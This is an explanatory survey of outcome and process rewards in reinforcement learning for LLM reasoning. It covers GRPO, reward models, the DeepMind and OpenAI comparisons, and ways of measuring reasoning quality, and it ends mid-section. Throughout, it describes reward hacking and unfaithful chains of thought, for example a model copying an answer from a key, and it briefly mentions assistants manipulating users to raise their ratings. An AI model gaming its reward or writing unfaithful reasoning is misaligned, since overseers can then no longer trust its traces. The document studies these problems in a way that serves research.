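# Process rewards, outcome rewards and their combinations: what the comparisons show

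## What is rewarded, and how the two signals are combined

Large language models can work through a mathematics or programming problem by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, whereas a process reward depends on the quality of the individual reasoning steps. Many schemes now combine both, in quite different ways. Researchers disagree about which scheme is best, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

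### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and a reasoning trace is the text it writes, including the final answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the training as a loop. The trainer gives the policy one problem several times, commonly 8 or 16, and collects the traces as a group. A checker scores each trace, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each trace did than its group. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make traces with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loop repeats with the updated policy.

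Suppose a train covers 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours, and a model makes eight attempts to work out how far it travels in 4 hours at the same speed. The algorithm reinforces successful attempts and steers away from failed ones, so it has nothing to compare if all eight attempts reach the correct answer of 240 kilometres or if all eight are wrong. Trainers sample many attempts at the same question to get a mix of the two.

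### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

The simplest source of an outcome reward is a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. For mathematics it compares numbers or symbolic expressions with a reference, and for code it runs tests. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) gives a typical rule, which extracts the final number from the response and assigns a reward of 1 if it lies within 0.00001 of the reference and 0 otherwise.

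An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned substitute for such a program. Developers label responses with known results as right or wrong, then train a language model to predict the label. In the standard version, which Lambert describes, they give every token (word or word fragment) its response's label, so the ORM estimates at each token the probability that the final answer will be right. The labels don't record mistakes in the reasoning. Some papers also call a plain verifier an ORM, but the difference matters because a policy can come to exploit the errors of a learned model during training.

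A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. That requires a rule for where steps begin and end, and the usual one is crude: Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, start a new step at every line break. Given a trace of K steps with labels y (1 for a valid step, 0 for an invalid one), training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

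where p_i is the PRM's estimate of the probability that step i is valid, given the problem and the steps before it. The loss is small when the estimates agree with the labels and grows steeply when the PRM is confident and wrong.

Many training schemes need one number per response, so they have to combine the step scores. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, discuss taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores together; others take the average. A trace with nine steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.2 gets 0.88 by averaging, 0.2 by the minimum and 0.13 by the product. Averaging nearly hides the bad step, but under the other two methods a single mistaken PRM score can give a good response a low overall score.

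### Where step labels come from

A verifier needs only a list of correct answers. Step labels are harder to get, and each method of collecting them has a typical flaw.

People can read a trace and mark every step, commonly with +1 if it is correct, 0 if neutral and −1 if incorrect. The mark concerns the step itself, whether or not the solution is heading for the right answer. This comes closest to measuring what a process reward is supposed to capture, but it is slow and costly; Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the expense prohibitive. They also note that steps after an error inherit it, so it is no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. They therefore label the trace up to a given point by whether it contains an error, which turns the task into finding the first mistake.

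A cheaper method estimates a step's value by having a model complete the solution many times from that step and recording the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Math-Shepherd, a public training set for PRMs, has labels of this kind. But the score measures later success, which can differ from the step's own correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates how a wrong step can score well because the model corrects itself afterwards, and a right step can score badly because the model makes a mistake later. The score also depends on which model writes the completions. Automatic labels can be poor enough to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly at locating first errors.

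Where a dataset includes worked solutions, a program can compare the policy's steps with the reference steps. Palandye and colleagues do this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A step scores 1 if its calculation matches an expected one, and the process reward is the share of steps that match. They acknowledge that rewarding each correct step can encourage a model to write too many, so they subtract a penalty when a trace is more than one and a half times as long as the reference. Matching can also miss correct steps in a solution that takes a different route. A worked solution to the train problem would find the speed, 60 kilometres an hour, and multiply it by 4. A pupil could also notice that 4 hours is 1.6 times 2.5 hours and multiply 150 by 1.6, which is correct, but the 1.6 does not appear in the reference. *StructReward* (2026) counts overlap with the reference only if the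 final answer is correct.

Another language model can act as judge. In one version of *ExpRL* (2026), the judge sees a single step and a reference solution, and is told to verify rather than solve, so it must not fill in missing reasoning or repair the policy's mistakes. Without that restriction, a capable judge might fill a gap itself and then credit the policy for it. Even a well-instructed judge may respond more to style than to substance. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) has a judge rate each trace from 1 to 5, and states that the rating reflects structural fluency, not absolute logical validity. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou) objects that neural judges of steps are opaque, biased and exposed to reward hacking, and proposes verifiable process rewards instead. These are attractive where a program can check the steps, but much ordinary reasoning is not in a form that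 a program can check.

Jia and colleagues try to avoid step labels by training their PRM on final answers alone. They treat a chain of reasoning as wrong if any step is wrong, and the PRM has to learn during training which step that was. The weakness of this method is that a trace with a bad step counts as error-free in training if it reaches the right answer.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

Most current work of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the point of comparison. For response i in a group of G, with reward r_i, the advantage is

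$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. With an outcome reward, every token of the response receives the same A_i. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

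When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share p of the group is right, each right response gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer a success is, the more weight it gets. One success among eight attempts gets about +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

Bay and Yearick prove that for such rewards the strength of the whole update on a problem equals σ, which is √(k(G−k))/G when k of G responses are right. It peaks at 0.5 when half the responses are right and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong. Such unanimous groups are common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, all the responses in a group of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues point out that only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy then acts on the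 model. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, while DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more.

Process scores can enter GRPO in two ways. One is to combine them into one reward per response and apply the formula unchanged. The other is to keep them separate, as the process version in *DeepSeekMath* does. It standardises each step score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. Early tokens therefore get credit or blame for what follows them, and credit can vary within a response.

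### One group of four responses

An invented example with four responses to the train problem shows how the two signals differ. A PRM or judge gives each response an overall process score between 0 and 1.

| Response | Working | Outcome reward | Process score | Advantage, outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and sound | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60; 60 × 4 = 240 | 1 | 0.9 | +1 |
| B: right but flawed | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 50; 50 × 4 = 240 | 1 | 0.3 | +1 |
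| C: wrong but fluent | 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60; 4 − 2.5 = 1.5; 60 × 1.5 = 90, given as the answer | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| D: wrong and poor | 150 × 4 = 600 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |

The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A and B each get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and C and D each get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update therefore makes B's two cancelling errors more likely, just as it does A's correct working. It also makes C's correct calculation of the speed less likely, along with the steps in D.

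Responses like B occur in practice. Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data. The problem asks for the fewest weighings needed to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model begins by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so nothing follows from the result. The model still gives the correct answer, "2", and the response receives the full reward.

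They also express this as a formula, where α is the chance that the policy reasons soundly and ε is the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the expected outcome reward is α + ε(1 − α). When α is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.68, and nearly one in eight right answers comes from unsound reasoning. Training can raise the expected reward by increasing either α or ε, and the outcome reward alone doesn't distinguish between them.

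Using process scores alone does not fix this. The same GRPO formula applied to scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 gives A about +1.15, B −0.82, C +0.82 and D −1.15. C, which has the wrong answer, is now reinforced, and B is discouraged along with D. These problems explain the interest in hybrids of the two signals.

### Five ways to combine them

The published hybrids fall into five families.

- A weighted sum adds the two rewards with fixed weights, R = λ·R_process + (1 − λ)·R_outcome, where the process part may be a share of matched steps, as in Palandye and colleagues, or a PRM's average step score, as in a baseline that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes.
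- A gate makes one signal decide whether the other counts at all, so that in *HaPRL* (2026), a method for agents that search images, the reward is the outcome multiplied by the process score and a wrong answer earns nothing.
- A fallback, the design of VeriGate, relies on the verifier whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers and turns to PRM scores only when every answer is wrong.
- A centred bonus adds to the outcome signal a process term measured against responses with the same outcome, either among the wrong answers, whose average process score is subtracted from each, as in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or among right answers only, as in *PAPO* (2026).
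- A filter, such as the PROF method of Ye and colleagues, uses process scores to choose which responses enter the update and keeps them out of the reward.

Much of the disagreement over these families is about whether to reward any part of a solution whose final answer is wrong. A weighted sum always gives some credit for steps that look good, even if the answer is wrong, while a gate on the final answer gives none. The designs in between give this credit under some condition, on the view that a nearly correct solution contains useful information.

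### What counts as better

Researchers judge these schemes on four things, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

Almost every study reports accuracy, the share of problems with a right final answer. Measuring reasoning errors requires checking the traces. The usual measure is the trace error rate, the share of right-answer responses that contain at least one wrong step. Response B has a right answer but at least one wrong step, so accuracy counts it as a success.

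Readability, or legibility, is how well a reader can follow the reasoning, whether or not it is correct. C, for example, is perfectly legible. Legible reasoning may also be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps don't reflect what actually produced the answer.

Resistance to exploitation concerns whether sustained training leads to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A policy can exploit an outcome reward by getting better at reaching correct answers without sound reasoning, and a process reward by writing steps that score well without being sound. Higher training scores alone therefore don't show that the reasoning has improved.

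## The first direct comparisons, 2022 and 2023

DeepMind published the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task in November 2022. In May 2023, OpenAI published a study that used harder problems and about 80 times as many human step labels. Both sides of the current debate still cite these studies. Defenders of outcome rewards can point to DeepMind's finding that the two kinds of feedback gave similar final-answer accuracy, while defenders of process rewards can point to DeepMind's figures on reasoning errors and OpenAI's finding that step labels produce a better scorer.

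### DeepMind's experiment on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used several methods to train a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K word problems.

The most outcome-based method, "final-answer RL", gave the model five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and no other human reasoning. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. This is cruder than GRPO because the model learns only to imitate its correct solutions, not to avoid its incorrect ones. The most process-based method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, without any reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning takes hundreds of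 tokens of human writing per problem, while final-answer RL takes between one and four.

Two further methods use a learned scorer inside the loop. ORM-RL keeps whichever of the 96 solutions the ORM scores highest. PRM-RL works one step at a time. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, the procedure keeps the one the PRM scores highest, and the model continues from there until it reaches an answer or has written 15 steps.

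To label data for the PRM, annotators looked at a problem, its reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because this was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the PRM was also trained mostly on final answers.

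Uesato and colleagues then measured the final-answer error rate, which is the share of all test problems that a method gets wrong, and the trace error rate, which is the share of its right-answer solutions that contain flawed reasoning. They left wrong answers out of the trace error rate because a teacher with an answer key can discard those at once, but may well miss a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. People marked 200 right-answer solutions from each of ten methods, with two raters per solution.

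Every method chose from 96 solutions to each test problem, and the rule for choosing has a large effect on the results. Majority voting picks the most common answer, then a random solution that reaches it. Reranking adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer, picks the answer with the largest total, and presents that answer's highest-scoring solution.

| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Trace error, % (rater range) | Final-answer error, % |
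|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuning + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM reranking | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning | ORM reranking | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning | PRM reranking | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
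| Fine-tuning + final-answer RL | ORM reranking | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM reranking | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuning + ORM-RL | ORM reranking | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning + PRM-RL | PRM reranking | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The lower end of each range counts an error only if both raters found one, and the upper end counts it if either did.

With majority voting, few-shot final-answer RL and fine-tuning had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But about one in five correct answers from final-answer RL had a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with about one in nine from fine-tuning. Final-answer RL therefore solved about 61% of all problems without a wrong step, and fine-tuning solved about 69%.

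One of the flawed solutions is to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. The model correctly calculates that he uses six masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct total for two days, 12.

Adding final-answer RL to the fine-tuned model lowered its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% and raised its trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%. Uesato and colleagues see this as support for the view that outcome training can teach a model to reach right answers for wrong reasons, though they note that the rise in trace error is not statistically significant. Trace error is also measured only among right answers, and the model gave more of those after RL, so the share of all problems solved with sound steps rose slightly, from about 69% to 70%.

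### How much of the improvement came from reranking

The models trained with ORM-RL and PRM-RL have trace errors of 3.4% and 3.8%, far below the 11.4% of plain fine-tuning. Most of that drop comes from reranking, which leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and changes only which of its 96 attempts is chosen. Reranking alone lowers trace error to 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, and final-answer error from 22.3% to 14.8% and 14.1%, respectively. Reinforcement learning then lowers final-answer error by another one or two percentage points and leaves trace error about the same.

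Training did improve the policy's results without reranking. When the fine-tuned model gets a single attempt and always writes the most probable next token, it fails on 41.1% of problems. The error rate falls to 35.0% after final-answer RL, 34.4% after PRM-RL and 31.2% after ORM-RL. With majority voting, PRM-RL and ORM-RL have similar error rates, 17.6% and 17.8%. So DeepMind found a benefit from training on a learned scorer, but no clear benefit from giving that scorer step labels.

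Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process feedback or a reward model that emulates it. They put the lowest trace error from direct final-answer RL at 12.4%, but that figure is for the few-shot model. A model that first imitated human solutions, was then trained with final-answer RL, and had its attempts reranked by the ORM reached 3.7%. A model trained with final-answer RL can therefore have low trace error if something else helps it reason well. This is consistent with their conclusion, since imitating human solutions is itself a form of process feedback.

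The measurements are also too noisy to support fine distinctions. On 200 solutions, the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution. Even the ranges for few-shot final-answer RL and fine-tuning, 7.9–31.7% and 4.8–18.0%, overlap considerably. The two raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. When most solutions are sound, raters can agree often by approving nearly everything. Annotators had agreed much more when locating first mistakes in the training data, with a kappa of 0.915. The researchers explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear-cut mistake, whereas errors in a solution with a right answer are subtler. One rater marked a solution as flawed because of a blank step before the answer, although the researchers would have accepted it.

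A smaller problem with the accuracy figures is that the researchers ran five rounds of reinforcement learning and kept the model with the lowest final-answer error on the test set, which probably makes the trained models look slightly better than they are. Trace error also doesn't measure how easily a reader can follow a sound solution, which later legibility measures are meant to assess.

### An outcome model that had partly learned to check steps

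Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with two sets of labels on 913 steps that people had marked. The outcome labels recorded whether the solution's final answer was right, and the process labels recorded whether all the steps so far were right. In the most surprising result, the ORM agreed with the process labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

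Part of this gap is expected. If a solution goes wrong at its sixth step, the first five steps have the process label "right" and the outcome label "wrong", and an ORM given only those five steps has little evidence of the later mistake. But the researchers repeated the comparison on last steps alone and got a similar result. At the last step, the two labels differ only for responses that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, so the ORM's scores tended to reflect whether the whole trace was correct.

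They suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. The reranking results fit this explanation. ORM reranking cut the fine-tuned model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, whereas a scorer that used only the final answer would have no way to choose a sound solution over a flawed one with the same answer. Training the few-shot model with ORM-RL instead of final-answer RL cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. Both figures include ORM reranking.

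The finding complicates a simple contrast between outcome and process supervision. An ORM is trained on the labels a verifier supplies, but its scores can distinguish responses with sound reasoning from those that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Evidence that an ORM improves reasoning therefore doesn't show that a plain verifier would.

Sound reasoning also seemed to make the scores more useful. When the fine-tuned model could skip the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its final-answer error on the rest fell about fivefold, to 2.7% with the PRM. With few-shot final-answer RL, the error fell threefold.

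Uesato and colleagues warn that the ORM result may be specific to mathematics. Wrong steps there seldom lead to the right answer, so learning to recognise correct steps helps a model predict correct answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would learn to score manipulation highly. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

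Later work supports both the finding and the warning. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the intermediate steps of mathematical solutions with steps from other solutions but kept the final step. The ORMs became markedly less accurate, so their scores had depended on the intermediate steps.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, used the same effect to train a judge model. The model reasons in writing about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is right. Only that last prediction earns a reward. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, the training raised one small model's F1 score from 63.8 to 77.7 and another's from 60.3 to 85.2.

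The written reasoning was essential. When the judge had to give its labels directly, training improved its step scores by only 0.7 points. Two older kinds of outcome-trained step scorer, which also work without written reasoning, reached only 45.3 and 41.5 on the same test. In one weaker model, accuracy on outcomes kept rising while the ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut to the verdict. Gains were smaller on tasks for AI agents, where often no single wrong step causes a failure.

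### OpenAI's experiment with 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) studied the narrower question of which kind of label produces the more reliable scorer. They used MATH, whose problems are much harder than GSM8K's, and fine-tuned their main models from the base version of GPT-4.

Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. Because they stopped at the first mistake, process and outcome labels both tell you the same thing about a correct solution, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, but only the process labels show where the first one is.

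The researchers chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a later simulation, they estimated that this kind of selection makes labels about 2.6 times as useful as uniform sampling does.

A fixed model, the generator, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Each scorer picked one solution per problem, a procedure called best-of-N selection, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step probabilities, and the ORM's was its prediction at the final token. The PRM's choices had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

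The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this time with 100 solutions per question. It got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics. It beat majority voting overall only because it did better on questions from the AMC mathematics competitions.

These large models don't give a clean comparison. The ORM had trained on about ten times as much data as the PRM, all of it sampled uniformly, while the PRM's data leaned heavily towards wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computing power. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the labellers. Three series of scorers trained on identical solutions and differed only in their labels:

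- process labels from the large PRM, for each step
- outcome labels from the large PRM, for the solution as a whole
- outcome labels from checking the final answer

When each scorer chose among 500 solutions, those trained on the large PRM's process labels did best at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large PRM's outcome labels came second, and those trained on final-answer labels came last. The gap between the two outcome-trained scorers comes from mislabelled training examples. A final-answer check marks a solution as right even if it reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, while the large PRM can mark it as wrong. The gap between training on the large PRM's process labels and on its outcome labels reflects the value of knowing where the mistake is.

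Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline because they think MATH probably exaggerates the problem of right answers from bad reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader. Final-answer labels are the better baseline for measuring what a model can learn from a plain verifier, since they are what a verifier provides.

DeepMind had found almost no difference between the two scorers when reranking the fine-tuned model's attempts, with final-answer error rates of 14.1% for the PRM and 14.8% for the ORM. OpenAI found a gap of nearly six points. Lightman and colleagues note that OpenAI's study used a more capable base model, harder problems and far more human feedback. The amount of feedback probably matters most, because DeepMind's PRM had fewer than 10,000 step labels and started out as a copy of the ORM. Lee and colleagues later trained both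 kinds of scorer on PRM800K from the same base models and again found the PRM better at choosing mathematical solutions. But in their tests across 14 domains, which used automatic step labels, the two performed about equally well.

OpenAI's study graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and didn't measure trace error. So it shows that step labels help a scorer pick solutions with correct answers, but not how many of those solutions used sound reasoning.

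### Choosing a solution and training on a score

Lightman and colleagues trained scorers and used them to choose among finished solutions. They say they did not try to improve the generator with reinforcement learning. Whether a PRM also makes a good reward for training is a separate question, because selection and training put very different amounts of optimization pressure on its mistakes.

Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's solutions is wrong in a way that a PRM scores as excellent. The chance of at least one such solution is less than 1% in a group of eight but 84% in a group of 1,860, and best-of-N selection may well pick it. So selection can exploit a scorer's errors too. OpenAI's results show a mild sign of this, as the ORM's choices on easy problems got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew. But selection doesn't change the generator, so the rate of such solutions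 stays at one in a thousand however often the test is repeated.

Training can change how often a model produces solutions that the PRM wrongly scores highly. Each high score makes similar solutions more likely, which leads to more reinforcement. A PRM that excels at selection may therefore still be a poor reward, because a fault that hardly matters in a selection test can come to dominate a long training run.

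The paper's experiments support the claim that process supervision performs better only for choosing among solutions. Readers of OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), could easily conclude that OpenAI had also trained a problem-solving model on step rewards. The announcement describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and reports that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, at least in mathematics.

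Of the two studies, only DeepMind's used a PRM to train a policy, and its PRM-RL applied little optimization pressure. The policy started from a model already trained on human solutions and imitated the highest-scoring steps for at most five rounds. PRM-RL and ORM-RL had about the same trace and final-answer errors.

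## How reasoning quality and legibility are measured

The trace error rate covers only wrong steps. A solution with no wrong steps can still be hard to follow, omit something the reader needs, or misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Studies often group these qualities under "reasoning quality", although a training method can improve one and damage another.

### Four properties of a trace

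A trace is valid if every step is correct and follows from the problem and the steps before it. It is legible if its reader can follow it, and complete if it contains every step the reader needs to get from the problem to the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The table uses the train problem (if a train travels 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours, how far does it travel in 4 hours?) to show how a trace can have some of these properties without the others, assuming a reader who knows only English.

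| Trace | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "150 ÷ 2.5 = 50, and 50 × 4 = 240." | Legibility | Validity |
| "60 × 4 = 240." | Validity, legibility | Completeness, because nothing explains the 60 |
| "Hundertfünfzig durch zweieinhalb ergibt sechzig, und sechzig mal vier ergibt zweihundertvierzig." | Validity, completeness | Legibility |
| "150 ÷ 2.5 = 60, and 60 × 4 = 240", from a model that copied 240 from an answer key in its prompt | Validity, legibility, completeness | Faithfulness |

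A faithful trace can also be invalid. If a model reaches 240 through two errors that cancel out, a trace that contains both accurately records bad reasoning. That trace would be more useful to someone supervising the model than error-free working that played no part in producing the answer.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that researchers can't measure it directly because they can't fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers can still test it indirectly. For example, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures causal importance by cutting traces short to see how early the model's final answer becomes likely, and separately measures whether the reasoning is sufficient.

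### Judging validity

People were already unreliable at marking steps on grade-school problems, and competition problems need expert markers and produce much longer traces. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge, as Ye and colleagues did to audit training that used their filter.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a judge model in a measure called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace. The older measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K requires at least one response with both the right answer and correct reasoning. If a model gives G responses to a problem, C of them with the right answer and D with correct reasoning as well, then

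$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that K responses picked at random contain no success. Suppose 4 of 16 responses have the right answer, but only 1 of those 4 has correct reasoning. For K = 4, Pass@K is 0.73 and CoT-Pass@K is 0.25. The ratio D/C, here 1/4, is one minus the trace error rate.

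Palandye and colleagues report a "CoT-Pass@1" that counts only whether a single attempt reaches the right answer. The name can cause confusion, because they score the validity of the reasoning separately. Their measures don't all favour the same reward.

Some researchers had found that outcome training made models more accurate on a single attempt, but that the base model caught up when both had many attempts. This suggested that training had only made existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues tested this by allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem for both the base model Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with outcome rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K. The difference was less clear on two easier test sets, and on a fifth set with many physics problems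 the trained model was no better.

One of the base model's lucky successes is its answer to an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The answer, 480, is correct, but the solution assumes without justification that the rhombus is a square. It then places the point where the diagonals cross on the hyperbola, although the problem puts that point at the origin.

The judge can also find problems that accuracy doesn't show. When Wen and colleagues ran the outcome training themselves, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

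CoT-Pass@K has several weaknesses as a measure of validity. Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, and tell the judge to look for omissions as well as errors, so a valid trace that skips a step may fail. The judge is also fairly small, at 8 billion parameters. It checked each trace three times, and the researchers reported results for one, two or three favourable verdicts. Repetition reduces random mistakes but not those the judge makes every time. People checked its verdicts only on selected difficult cases, which doesn't give an error rate for the rest.

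Large values of K make these errors more serious. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that Pass@K tends to emphasise lucky hits rather than reliability, and CoT-Pass@K probably has the same bias because it has the same form. Suppose 20 of 1,024 responses reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the judge accepts one flawed trace in ten. It would then accept at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time, and the problem would count as solved. Such leniency would help the base model, so it can't explain the gap Wen and colleagues found, but a judge that favoured the trained model's style could explain it.

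### Length, number of steps and language

Some studies use quantities that a program can count, most obviously length. Length is ambiguous, because a short trace may be concise or may leave out the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that a trace containing only "the answer is 5" would score very well on any measure of brevity. Palandye and colleagues compare the number of steps with the number in a reference solution, which is also ambiguous, because an extra step may be padding or a useful check.

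Language mixing is a more specific sign of poor readability, and DeepSeek tested what it costs to suppress it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

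$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

Training adds the language-consistency reward to the rest of the reward, giving a weighted sum of an outcome reward and a measure of presentation. To isolate the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero wouldn't have isolated that effect, because R1 also learned from thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek still used the reward because it made the output more readable and matched human preferences.

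This clean comparison of training signals shows only a small conflict between accuracy and using one language. But the measure is narrow. English words in a meaningless order would get the full language reward, and the experiment didn't test whether people understood the traces better.

The conflict can be sharper when the question isn't in English. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that R1 still mixes languages, and that restricting its reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improves results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Switching languages can therefore help the model solve the problem while making the trace useless to the person who asked. A switch is a reasonable sign of poor legibility for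 that person, but weak evidence about whether the reasoning is valid.

### Rating legibility and coverage from 0 to 4

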